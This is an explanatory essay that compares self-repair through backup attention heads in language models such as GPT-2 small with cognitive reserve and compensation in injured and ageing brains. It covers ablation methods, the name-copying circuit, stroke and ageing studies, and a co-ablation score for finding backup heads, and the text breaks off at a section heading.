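# Self-Repair in Language Models and Cognitive Reserve: Whether Backup Circuits Can Be Relied On for Safety

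## What is being compared: brain damage and disabled parts of a language model

When researchers disable part of a trained language model, the remaining parts often make up for some of the loss. This is called self-repair. Similarly, of two patients with much the same brain damage, one may have dementia while the other still manages her own affairs. The capacity behind this difference is usually called cognitive reserve, and one proposed explanation is that other brain networks compensate for the damage.

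The resemblance raises two questions. The first is whether models and brains compensate in the same way or only appear to from outside. The second is whether developers can rely on self-repair to keep a model refusing harmful requests, as it was trained to do, when some of the components behind the refusal fail.

### One case from each side

The Nun Study, which the epidemiologist David Snowdon began in 1991, followed 678 Catholic sisters aged 75 and over. The sisters took tests of memory and daily functioning every year and agreed to donate their brains for autopsy. *Healthy aging and dementia* (2003) describes two contrasting cases. A 92-year-old sister had dementia, and her brain had the lesions of Alzheimer's disease, which are plaques of the protein amyloid-beta between nerve cells and tangles of the protein tau inside them. An 85-year-old sister also had many Alzheimer's lesions, as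 well as a genetic predisposition to the disease, but her cognitive and physical function remained good. The comparison is imperfect because the older sister also had vascular lesions.

In larger samples too, some people with Alzheimer's pathology had dementia and others did not. In *Contribution of health history and neuropathologic changes to the likelihood of dementia*, Melikyan, Al-darsani and colleagues (2026) studied 235 people with intermediate or high levels of Alzheimer's pathology from a Californian study of people over 90. Of these, 158 had dementia and 77 had normal cognition, and the average age at death was about 98 in both groups. Of the 114 with high levels, 25 had normal cognition. The autopsy study *Neuropathological and transcriptomic characteristics of the aged brain* found no dementia in 8 of 32 donors with severe tangle pathology.

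However, people with equally heavy plaques do not necessarily have equal brain damage. *Alzheimer's Disease and Non-Demented High Pathology Control Nonagenarians* (Maarouf, Daugs and colleagues, 2011) compared eight very old people who had heavy plaques and no dementia with six who had dementia. One of the eight, a man who died at 100, had a plaque score of 14 out of 15 but had scored 29 out of 30 on his last standard test of mental function. But the group with dementia had almost twice as much amyloid in the walls of the brain's blood vessels, and more tangles in the frontal cortex. Some of what looks like reserve is therefore probably less disease, of a kind that matching people by their plaques misses. There may also be a limit to what anyone can withstand. *The Nun Study* (Clarke, Etemadmoghadam and colleagues, 2025), a review of that study's thirty years, describes an analysis that found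 nobody with normal cognition at the last of the six stages by which pathologists grade the spread of tangles.

The language model example comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by present standards. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave it unfinished sentences about two people. One says that Mary and John went to the store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this form, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The researchers traced the answer to a few parts of the model, called attention heads, that copy the name into place. When they switched off all of those heads at once, the model's margin in favour of the right name shrank by only 5%, because other heads, which do little of this work in the intact model, now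 supplied the name.

Stern's (2025) *A framework for concepts of reserve and resilience in aging* presents a consensus definition of cognitive reserve as a property of the brain that allows better performance than one would expect from the ageing, injury or disease the brain has undergone. Stern separates cognitive reserve from brain maintenance, which means having accumulated less damage, and from brain reserve, the physical state of the brain at a given moment. Broche-Pérez, Díaz-Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reserve and adaptive resilience*, list compensation separately, as one plausible mechanism by which function survives. Compensation is therefore the proper counterpart of self-repair. Cognitive reserve is broader, and researchers infer it from differences between people with the same amount of damage, whereas an experimenter can observe self-repair inside a single model.

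### How a transformer turns text into scores

The language models discussed here take a stretch of text and predict what comes next. A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each position in the text starts with its token's vector, and the layers add to it in turn. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

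Each layer adds to the stream in two ways. The first is through attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 12 per layer. Only heads can move information from one position in the text to another. A head compares a vector computed at the current position (the query) with one computed at each position up to and including it (the keys), and turns the matches into weights. It uses these weights to mix another set of vectors from those positions (the values), then adds the result to the stream at the current position. In the example sentence, a head at the final "to" may put most of its weight on "Mary", and its addition to the stream will then push the prediction towards "Mary".

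The second kind of addition comes from an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix to get many intermediate values, called neurons, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and adds a combination of the results back into the stream. In some models, the MLP layer takes its input after the attention heads in the same layer have made their additions. In others, such as the Pythia models discussed later, the attention heads and the MLP layer run in parallel, so neither's output is available to the other until the next layer.

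With a standing for the summed output of the attention heads in layer l, m for the output of the MLP layer, and z for the stream, the whole scheme is:

z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Each part adds to the stream without overwriting what is already there, so a later part can cancel an earlier one only by adding its opposite. The final stream is therefore a sum with one term for each contributor. A component is any of these contributors, whether a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

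After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the stream by a matrix with one row per token, so a component raises a token's logit to the extent that its output points in the direction of that token's row. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the gaps between logits. The average gap between the right and the wrong name in GPT-2 small is 3.56, which means odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. If that gap shrinks by 5%, the odds are still about 29 to 1.

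Just before that multiplication, the model divides the final stream by a measure of the stream's size, which keeps the numbers in a steady range. This final normalisation is called LayerNorm or RMSNorm, depending on the variant. It makes each component's influence depend on all the others. Suppose the stream had only two entries, 3 and 4. Their root mean square is about 3.54, and dividing by it gives 0.85 and 1.13. If the component that supplied the 4 is removed, the root mean square of 3 and 0 is about 2.12, so the first entry becomes 1.41 instead of 0.85, even though the 3 itself did not change.

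### Circuits and the three kinds of ablation

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues represent the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and look for the part of the graph that produces the behaviour. They test a candidate circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour persists.

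That test can miss backup circuits. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model containing two identical circuits, either of which is enough to give the right answer. If a researcher finds only one of them, it will pass the test because it can do the task alone. The researcher discovers the second only after removing the first from the full model and seeing that the model still succeeds. Wang and colleagues therefore also ask that a circuit be complete, meaning that the circuit and the whole model should still behave alike as researchers remove more of the components the two share.

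Disabling a component is called ablation. Because the stream is a sum, ablating a component means choosing what to add in place of its usual output.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero. It is the simplest choice but a rather disruptive one, because zero may be a value the component never produces in ordinary use, and later components may depend on its average output as a constant background. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. It can also disturb the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, zeroed a head in a small Pythia model and found that the correct token's logit sometimes went up, even where the head had been supporting that token.

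Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference texts. This keeps what is constant across the set and removes what varies, so the choice of set determines what the ablation deletes. For the name task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. The average still contained the information that a name belonged in a certain place, but not which name it was or that one of the names had occurred twice.

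Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output the same component gave on a different text. The replacement is a value the component really produces, but any single replacement also reflects incidental details of the text it came from. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) therefore used replacements from 15 other prompts in *The Hydra Effect*. The ablated layer's own contribution fell to about zero when averaged over these replacements, but varied widely from one to the next.

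The choice of ablation method sometimes makes little difference. *Successor Heads* (2023) examined a head that continues ordered sequences, such as days of the week, and measured how much of its benefit to the model's predictions came from that job. The share was 27% with mean ablation and 30% with resample ablation. Still, a figure for how much a model recovers is hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenters put in place of the missing component.

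### Direct effect and total effect

Researchers can measure a component's contribution to a logit in two ways, and the results differ because of self-repair. The direct effect is what the component adds to the logit through its own output, with all other components held fixed. To measure it, a researcher runs the model normally, then swaps the component's output for the replacement in the final stream. The total effect is the full change in the logit when the researcher makes the same swap in the middle of the run and every later component recomputes its output from the altered stream.

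Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The table uses invented numbers for the rest of such a model and, for simplicity, leaves the final normalisation unchanged.

| Contribution to the correct token's logit | Intact model | Head ablated, other components frozen | Head ablated, other components free to respond |
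|---|---|---|---|
| The ablated head | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A later head | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Everything else | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Logit | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

The fall from 3.0 to 2.5 is the direct effect, and the fall from 3.0 to 2.8 is the total effect. The self-repair is the 0.3 that the later head restored.

The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. An early component may add nothing towards the correct token itself while later components depend heavily on its output. Its direct effect is then close to zero and its total effect is large, as McGrath and colleagues found in the early layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. For most prompts and layers, however, they found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a component removes its own contribution and may also break whatever depends on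 it.

### Fixed weights and a changing brain

Researchers run ablation tests on a model after its training is over, so its weights, the numbers that determine what each component computes, stay fixed. Unlike a damaged brain, the model therefore can't learn from the loss. If a later head contributes more after the ablation, it does so because its input has changed, and this adjustment happens within the computation of a single token. If researchers restore the missing output, the model gives the same answer it gave before.

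An injured brain keeps changing. Alzheimer's disease develops over years, and nerve cells may change during that time. Clarke and colleagues report that sisters with Alzheimer's pathology but no symptoms had larger nerve cells in the hippocampus, a region essential to memory, than healthy sisters or those with impairment or dementia. The enlargement may be an early reaction to the disease or a mechanism that holds off its symptoms. It is hard to tell which from an autopsy, because it shows the brain at only one point in time.

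The evidence from models is also better controlled. An experimenter can run the same model on the same sentence with and without a given head and read every intermediate value in both runs. The autopsy studies compare different people, whose brains differed to begin with and whose disease differed somewhat. A model that still performs well after an ablation is using weights it already had, whereas a person who copes with brain damage may have had the means from the start or may have developed them while the damage was spreading.

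## How injured and ageing brains compensate

Stern's account of cognitive reserve gives two possible reasons why some people cope well with brain damage, as Martins, Joanette and Monchi (2015) explain in *The implications of age-related neurofunctional compensatory mechanisms*. Neural reserve is greater efficiency or capacity in the networks healthy people normally use for a task. In neural compensation, a person with brain damage also uses networks that healthy people do not normally use for that task.

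Brain reserve and brain maintenance, by contrast, concern the brain's physical state. A person with more nerve cells, or more connections between them, has more brain reserve. Perneczky, Kempermann and colleagues (2019), in *Translational research on reserve against neurodegenerative disease*, trace the idea to a 1968 study in which six people had many plaques but dementia scores close to zero. Someone whose brain has been well maintained has more brain reserve at 80 and less damage to compensate for.

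When the attention heads that usually supply the right name in GPT-2 small are removed, other heads supply it instead. Those heads do little of this work in the intact model, so the change resembles neural compensation. A larger model with more heads has something like more brain reserve. Brain maintenance has no counterpart, because a model's weights do not deteriorate with age.

Broche-Pérez and colleagues define compensation as recruitment that improves cognition. By that definition, extra brain activity after damage counts as compensation only if it helps, and most disputes in this field are about whether it does.

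### How researchers measure reserve

McQuail, Dunn and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Reserve in Model Systems for Mechanistic Discovery*, list three things that a study of reserve in people has to measure: cognitive performance, the state of the brain, and reserve itself. To assess the state of the brain, researchers may measure the thickness of the cortex or the volume of grey matter. They can't observe reserve directly, so they use a stand-in such as years of education, occupation or IQ.

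They then check whether the stand-in changes the relation between damage and performance. With education as the stand-in, the simplest version is:

performance = a + b × damage + c × education + d × damage × education

Each unit of damage changes a person's test score by b + d × education, with education measured in years. Suppose one unit lowers scores by 5 points in people with 8 years of schooling but by only 3 points in people with 16 years. Then b is −7 and d is 0.25, and the positive d is the evidence for reserve. If both groups lost 5 points per unit and the more educated group started higher, d would be zero. That group would still score better at every level of damage, but education would not have reduced the effect of the damage.

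A positive d could still have other explanations. Perneczky and colleagues note that people with more schooling may simply be better at the tests doctors use to diagnose dementia, which would make the reasoning circular. More educated people also tend to have healthier habits. In research on bilingualism, some studies found that speaking two or more languages delayed a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by almost five years, but a later meta-analysis found that protective effects were more common in studies that looked back at patients' histories than in studies that followed people over time. This suggests that education or something else about bilingual people may explain part of the benefit.

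Another method is to predict each person's score from the state of their brain and count any surplus as reserve. The surplus also reflects whatever the brain measure missed, such as tangles when researchers count only plaques. Rizzuti, Berretta and colleagues (2026), in *Leisure Activities*, reviewed 83 studies of pastimes that might build cognitive reserve and noted that none had measured it directly. Studies of this kind can show that damage impairs some people less than others. To find out why, researchers have to look at what the brain does after damage.

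### Degeneracy and spare capacity

*A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production* (Chang and Lambon Ralph, 2020) discusses two ideas about what might allow the brain to compensate. One is degeneracy, the ability of structurally different systems to perform the same function. If several networks can each support speech, a person who loses one may be able to use another, including one that is normally quiet or normally does something other than language.

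The other idea is variable neurodisplacement. The name comes from car engines that shut off some of their cylinders when the driver needs little power. Brain activity uses a lot of energy, so the brain may likewise turn down part of a network when a task is easy and turn it up again when the task gets harder. If another part of the network is damaged, the part that was turned down for easy tasks could stay turned up permanently.

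The two ideas are compatible, and both may apply to the same brain. Degeneracy is closer to what happens in GPT-2 small, where different heads can supply the same name. The argument from energy does not carry over, because the model runs all 144 of its heads on every token and saves no energy when a head contributes nothing.

### A network model of recovery from stroke

Chang and Lambon Ralph built a small artificial network to see whether these ideas could explain how people recover speech after a stroke. The network's task is to repeat words, which it does by receiving three speech sounds one after another and then producing them in the same order. Two separate pathways, one for each hemisphere, lead from the input to the output, and each has two layers of simple units. The left pathway has 60 units in each layer and the right has 30, because in most people the left hemisphere has more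 capacity for language.

Chang and Lambon Ralph trained 20 copies of the network from different random starting points, on 200 words for 300,000 presentations. The trained networks correctly repeated more than 98% of the words and more than 96% of made-up words absent from training. The left pathway contributed more than its larger number of units alone would explain, because those units were also more active on average.

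To simulate a stroke, Chang and Lambon Ralph disabled half the units in the first layer of the left pathway and added random noise to that layer's connections. Accuracy collapsed, then partly recovered over another 100,000 training presentations before levelling off below where it had been. The same lesion on the right caused only minor errors, which soon disappeared. Stroke patients show a similar imbalance. In a study they used for comparison, 151 of 307 patients with left-sided strokes had trouble repeating words, but only 5 of 93 with right-sided strokes did.

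The site of recovery depended on the size of the lesion. After mild damage on the left, the surviving units there took over most of the lost function. After severe damage, too few of those units remained, so the network relied mainly on the right pathway, which restored only part of the function. Retraining could compensate for the loss of up to about 35% of the layer, but beyond that some impairment was permanent.

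The mild lesions also reproduced a pattern seen in brain scans of patients who recovered well, in which activity in the right hemisphere rose early and then fell as the left recovered. This may explain why some researchers credit the right hemisphere with recovery while others consider its activity a bad sign. Patients who still depend on the right hemisphere long after a stroke tend to be those with the most damage on the left, so right-sided activity can accompany poor speech even if it is helping.

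Activity was a poor guide to what a pathway contributed. After a moderate lesion on the left, activity on the right rose quickly while accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy improved later, as the units' connections became better tuned. It was much more closely related to how well the similarities between a layer's activity patterns for different words matched the similarities between the correct outputs. A brain scan that shows only how active a region is could therefore mislead about what that region contributes.

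According to an older theory, the left hemisphere normally suppresses the right, and damage to the left releases it. Chang and Lambon Ralph's network recovered without any connections between its two sides. When they added connections and let training set the values, not all of them became inhibitory. When they allowed only inhibitory connections, training reduced most of them to nearly zero. Release from suppression is therefore not needed to explain the pattern of recovery, although such a simple network cannot rule it out in the brain. The network recovered from right-sided damage somewhat better than patients do.

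The network is a weaker match for self-repair, because it models relearning and self-repair involves no learning. After the moderate left lesion, it could barely do the task until further training had changed its weights, whereas GPT-2 small kept 95% of its margin for the right name with its weights fixed. The lesions also differ in severity, since disabling half a layer and adding noise is much cruder than switching off a few heads.

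### Compensation within seconds

A closer biological parallel to self-repair would be compensation that happens too fast for relearning. Janelia Research Campus' *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016) describes an example from the laboratories of Karel Svoboda and Shaul Druckmann. The researchers taught mice to move in a particular direction after a delay of several seconds, during which a group of neurons at the front of the brain kept the plan active. Partway through the delay, they briefly silenced these neurons with a laser. Once they turned the laser off, the neurons' activity caught up to where it would have been without the interruption, rather than resuming from where it had stopped, and the mice moved in the correct direction.

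Druckmann's modelling suggested that the two sides of the brain each held the plan and could correct each other. To test this, the researchers silenced both sides at once, and found that activity recovered poorly and the mice often failed. When they cut the link between the two sides and silenced only one, the silenced side did not recover.

This experiment shows cause and effect much more clearly than a brain scan can, but it differs from self-repair in two ways. First, the silenced neurons worked again once the laser was off, and the other side of the brain restored what they had lost, whereas an ablated head stays ablated and other heads must compensate for it. Second, both sides of the mouse's brain were already carrying the plan before the disruption, while the backup heads in GPT-2 small were doing little of the task before the ablation.

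Researchers can briefly disturb a patch of a person's cortex with magnetic pulses applied through the skull. Chang and Lambon Ralph describe a study that did this to the left anterior temporal lobe, which helps people understand word meanings. Activity in the matching region on the right increased, and an analysis of how the two regions influenced each other suggested that the right one was supporting the left one more than before. A study of Broca's area, a left frontal region involved in speech, had similar results.

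In another stimulation study, healthy volunteers had to come up with words, and activity again fell on the left and rose on the right. The researchers concluded that the left had stopped suppressing the right. Chang and Lambon Ralph object that the study did not examine how the influence between the two regions had changed, so the result fits active support from the right just as well. Either way, an intact brain can shift activity across hemispheres without weeks of recovery. The shift alone does not show that the volunteers performed any better.

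### Compensation over months

Most of the evidence on slower recovery comes from brain scans of people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke in the left hemisphere. In *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, Wilson and Schneck (2020) reviewed 86 such studies, containing 561 relevant analyses, and found three widespread problems.

The first problem is difficulty. People with aphasia find language tasks harder than healthy people do, make more mistakes and take longer. Extra activity may therefore reflect effort or error, not a new way of processing language. The second problem is the choice of control task. Researchers locate language areas by subtracting the activity during a control task from the activity during a language task. If the subtraction does not pick out the language areas of healthy people, it cannot show that language has moved in patients. The third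 problem is chance. A scan covers thousands of points, and if a researcher tests 10,000 of them at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 will seem to show an effect when there is none.

Wilson and Schneck found that few of these claims were well supported. They found strong evidence that the left-sided language areas are less active in people with aphasia than in healthy people, and that patients with more activity in those areas have better language skills. The evidence that patients make extra use of the matching areas on the right was modest and equivocal. They found no compelling evidence that patients recruit new areas on the left or the general-purpose networks used for demanding tasks. They also found no compelling evidence, in studies that followed patients over time, that the language network reorganises.

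In *The multidimensional nature of aphasia recovery post-stroke*, Stefaniak, Geranmayeh and Lambon Ralph (2022) scanned 26 patients about two weeks and again about four months after a stroke. Fluency, the processing of speech sounds, and a combination of word meaning and reasoning recovered independently of one another. Patients whose fluency improved showed rising activity in several frontal and temporal regions, but improvement in the other two abilities was associated with falling activity. In one frontal region, rising activity accompanied better fluency but worse recovery of the other two abilities, so greater activity is not a general sign of recovery.

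In a newer study, *Independent contributions of language activations in left and right temporal cortex* (Schneck, Levy and colleagues, 2026), Wilson and Schneck's group tried to avoid the three problems from their review. They compared 70 people with aphasia to 45 healthy people. The task adapted to each person's performance in the scanner to keep the difficulty even.

The amount and location of the damage, along with background factors such as age, explained 66.5% of the variation in the patients' language scores. Adding the activity of three language areas raised this to 76.8%. Of two patients with similar lesions, the one with strong activity in the left posterior temporal lobe scored 7.9 out of 10, and the one with almost none scored 1.8. Activity in the matching area on the right also predicted better language, but it explained only another 1.9% of the variation beyond all the other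 factors.

No region was more active in the patients than in the healthy group, and the right temporal area was less active. Patients with more activity there may already have had a more capable right hemisphere before the stroke, which would be neural reserve rather than compensation. Schneck and colleagues scanned each patient at only one stage of recovery, so they could not tell whether this was the case, and they note that their study does not establish what caused the better outcomes. *Dynamic functional reorganization in post-stroke aphasia*, a 2026 review, is more favourable. It links the lasting benefits of intensive naming practice to activity near the lesion and in the right temporal lobe, though this is also a correlation.

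### Compensation over decades

Older people often have more activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, than younger people doing the same task, and less in the visual areas at the back. They also tend to use both sides of the prefrontal cortex where younger people use mainly one. Many researchers have interpreted these patterns as compensation. According to *Increased Prefrontal Activity with Aging Reflects Nonspecific Neural Responses* (Gregory, 2020), one reason is that an early study found better performance in people with a larger age-related increase in frontal activity.

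Other results are harder to interpret. Martins and colleagues describe a memory experiment in which only the older participants used a second network, around the right hippocampus, and those who used it more did worse. The second network may not have helped, or their main network may have been failing and they would have done even worse without the second. A follow-up study found that older people used the second network more if they had less grey matter in part of the main one. This fits compensation, but also a failing network that no longer keeps activity within its usual bounds.

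Researchers risk counting every result as compensation. In a study of sentence comprehension, older people who did well had extra activity in some brain areas, and those who did badly had extra activity in another. Martins and colleagues suggest that both may be neural compensation, successful in the first group and unsuccessful in the second. If extra activity counts as compensation however well people perform, researchers cannot use scans to show that it is something else.

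Morcom and Henson (2018) tested the compensation account in *Increased Prefrontal Activity with Aging Reflects Nonspecific Neural Responses Rather than Compensation*. In their first experiment, 123 adults aged 19 to 88 made up stories linking objects to background scenes while in a scanner, and later tried to recall the scenes. As expected, the difference in prefrontal activity between scenes that people later remembered and scenes they forgot was larger in older people. Morcom and Henson then tried to predict from the detailed pattern of brain activity which scenes a person would remember. If the extra prefrontal activity was helping, adding activity from the prefrontal cortex to activity from the visual areas should have improved the prediction more often in older people.

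It did not. The data were about 11 times more probable without such an increase with age than with one. A second experiment, in which 115 other adults remembered the directions of moving dots for a few seconds, favoured the same conclusion by about 10 to 1. Morcom and Henson concluded that the prefrontal cortex responds less specifically or less efficiently with age. *Cerebral hyperactivation across the Alzheimer's disease pathological cascade*, a later review, accepts that the finding casts doubt on compensation but asks for independent confirmation.

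Henson and Morcom have since found a case that passes their test. In *Neural evidence of functional compensation for fluid intelligence in healthy ageing* (2025), Knights, Henson, Morcom and colleagues scanned 223 adults who were solving odd-one-out puzzles. Two regions were more active on hard puzzles both in older people and in people who performed better. One was in the frontal cortex and the other was the cuneus, a visual area at the back of the brain. With age, only the cuneus added more information about the task beyond what the usual problem-solving network provided, so the frontal region again failed the test.

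The cuneus result is some of the best evidence for compensation in healthy ageing, but it has another possible explanation. Most people other than the oldest had more activity in the cuneus on easy puzzles than on hard ones, so older people may have lost some ability to suppress the area when it would distract them. Knights and colleagues think this is less likely, because it would not explain why people with more activity there did better.

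### Whether brain areas can take on new functions

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, raise a more basic objection. They accept that people recover from brain injuries, but deny that any area of the cortex takes over a function it did not already have the capacity to perform. They count an area as reorganised only if it receives a new input and performs a computation that it does not perform in a normal brain, and only if both changes matter for behaviour.

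The classic evidence against Makin and Krakauer comes from monkeys that had lost all sensation in one arm. The part of the cortex that had represented the arm now responded to touches on the face, over a distance of 10 to 14 millimetres along the cortex. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* reports that the researchers called this massive cortical reorganisation. Makin and Krakauer reply that maps of the cortex often label each spot with whatever input drives it most strongly. Suppose a spot responds to the arm with a strength of 10 and to the face with a strength of 3, so the map labels it "arm". Once the arm's signals are gone, the map labels it "face", even if its response to the face is still 3.

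One explanation for recovery is that the brain strengthens responses it already had, as a study of mice illustrates. Each whisker has its own small patch of cortex, but some cells in neighbouring patches also respond to it. After researchers destroyed one whisker's patch, no additional cells nearby began responding to that whisker. Cells that already responded to it became more responsive, but only after the researchers had plucked all the other whiskers, which forced the mouse to rely on that one.

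Experiments on newborn ferrets are harder for Makin and Krakauer to explain. Researchers redirected signals from the eyes to the auditory system, and the auditory cortex developed a map of visual orientations much like the one in normal visual cortex. The ferrets could detect light through this route, and lost the ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired area. Makin and Krakauer reply that detecting light requires only a general ability to detect signals, which auditory cortex already has, and that nobody showed that the ferrets used the orientation map. This defence is difficult to refute, because they can always attribute what an area learns to do to a capacity it had from the start.

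If Makin and Krakauer are right, the injured brain is more like an ablated language model than it first appears, since both would rely on abilities they already had. But the mice needed experience to strengthen the surviving cells, whereas a backup head responds the first time the primary heads are missing.

### What would show true recruitment

To show that a brain has recruited an area to compensate for damage, researchers would need evidence of three things:

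1. New activity: the area does more during the task than it did before the damage, in the same person and at the same level of difficulty.
2. A causal contribution: disrupting the area makes performance worse, and more so than it would in a healthy person.
3. A benefit: the person performs better than they would have if the area had gone on working as before.

Scans can provide the first kind of evidence, but few studies have scans from before the damage, so most compare patients with other people. It also helps to test whether the activity carries information about the task, as Morcom and Henson did, because activity that carries none is unlikely to be helping.

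The second requires interfering with the area. Wilson and Schneck mention old observations of patients who had recovered from aphasia. Some lost their language again after a second stroke, this time on the right, and others lost it temporarily when doctors anaesthetised the right hemisphere. These patients evidently depended on the right hemisphere, though perhaps they always had to some extent. Magnetic stimulation lets researchers run such tests deliberately and reversibly, and Hartwigsen, Stockert and colleagues (2020) used it on stroke patients in *Short-term modulation of the lesioned language network*.

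The third is the hardest to establish in a person, because nobody can rerun a patient's recovery with one area held at its old level of activity. An experimenter can do nearly this in a language model by ablating the primary heads while holding a later head's output fixed.

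## Backup attention heads in a small language model

Researchers have run this experiment on GPT-2 small with the name task described earlier ("Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to"). The correct answer, Mary, is the indirect object of the second clause, so they call the task indirect object identification. A simple rule solves it: find the names mentioned so far, discard any that occurs twice, and give the remaining one.

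### How GPT-2 small chooses the name

Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. They label each head by its layer and its place in the layer, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

When the model reaches the second "John", a few early heads detect that the name has occurred before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads because they reduce attention to the subject of the sentence, carry this information to the final word, "to". There it changes the queries of the name-mover heads, so that they attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The name-mover heads copy whichever name they attend to into the residual stream, which raises that name's logit.

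The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. When Wang and colleagues reversed only the position information, the model's margin for the right name fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name scored higher. Reversing only the name information lowered the margin to 1.77.

The three name-mover heads are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Wang and colleagues found them by replacing each head's output in the original run with its output on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, letting the change affect the final logits but no other head. The margin fell most for these three, which on average put 59% of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would add to the stream if it attended only to one name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens whose logits the name-mover heads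 raised most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to the right name, but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and suggest that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

### How Wang and colleagues found the backups

Most types of head in the circuit came in several copies, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The margin hardly fell, so they searched again for heads that directly affect the answer, this time in the model without those three heads.

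Wang and colleagues took the heads that now raised the margin and picked the eight that had no other role in the circuit and an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. They called these heads backup name movers. Four of them behave much like the original name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John" and copies that, and one attends to the second "John". "Backup" therefore describes how these heads' contribution changes after the ablation, and does not imply that they all work the same way.

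The backups also compensate only for damage to the last step of the task. Wang and colleagues kept their circuit, including the backups, and ablated every other head. Removing the three name movers from this circuit left a margin of 2.11, but removing the four S-inhibition heads left only 0.24. A fault earlier in the circuit can therefore disable the name movers and their backups together. A misleading sentence can also cause errors that the backups don't prevent. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, so that both names occurred twice, the intact model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time.

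Even with the backups, the circuit did not fully pass Wang and colleagues' test of completeness. When they removed some sets of heads, the circuit's margin differed from the full model's by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The full model evidently had ways of finding the name that the researchers had not identified.

### Scoring a head by how much its importance grows

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by studying a single task in detail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a general procedure for finding them. A researcher supplies a set of primary heads, and the procedure ranks every other head by how much more its ablation changes the output when the primary heads are ablated too.

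Write z for the model's logits, S for the set of primary heads and u for the head under test. The effect of ablating u is calculated twice:

effect with S present = z(nothing ablated) − z(u ablated)

effect with S removed = z(S ablated) − z(S and u ablated)

score(u) = size of the effect with S removed − size of the effect with S present

Each effect is a list of changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. To turn the list into a single size, Gong and colleagues take the variance of the changes, weighting each token by the probability p that the intact model gives it, and average the result over the test sentences. For changes v with weighted mean m, the size on one sentence is:

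size(v) = Σ p × (v − m)²

The size is zero if every logit changes by the same amount, as it should be, since only the gaps between logits matter.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "Mary" with a probability of 0.9 and "John" with a probability of 0.1. If ablating a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by x and doesn't change the logit of "John", the size of the effect is 0.09x². The table applies this formula to three invented heads.

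| Head | Fall in "Mary" logit, S present | Fall in "Mary" logit, S removed | Size, S present | Size, S removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 0.0891 |
| Always important | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers can identify a backup head only by comparing its role in the intact and damaged models. It appears minor in the intact model, and looking at the damaged model alone doesn't reveal whether it was important all along.

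The procedure removes all the primary heads together because a backup might respond only when several are missing. If a head supplied the name only when all three name movers were missing, removing it with one name mover at a time would not detect its backup role. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed heads, including those that involve several primary heads at once.

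### Why a backup can be invisible in the intact model

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups cannot be found by measuring heads one at a time in the intact model. Their proof constructs a very simple model with a backup b and an irrelevant head n. Both have an activation of 1, which drops to 0 when a researcher ablates them. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone. The logits are:

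logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

Here w is a change that favours the right answer, such as adding 2 to the logit of "Mary". The irrelevant head does not appear in the formula.

In the intact model q is 1, so the term with b is multiplied by zero and the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating b therefore changes nothing, and neither does ablating n. The derivative of the logits with respect to b, (1 − q) × w, is also zero. Because b and n have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect, any score calculated from these three measurements must rate them equally.

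When the researcher removes the primary heads, q is 0 and the bracket equals b. The backup then supplies all of w, and the model's answer stays exactly the same. If the researcher also ablates b, "Mary" loses the 2 points, but ablating n still has no effect. The backup therefore gets a positive score, while the irrelevant head gets zero.

An audit that tests components one by one could therefore miss a working backup. But the proof covers only those three measurements and assumes a perfectly dormant backup, which the real backups in GPT-2 small are not. Other evidence from the intact model, such as a head's attention pattern, might still reveal a backup.

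### How well the score finds the known backups

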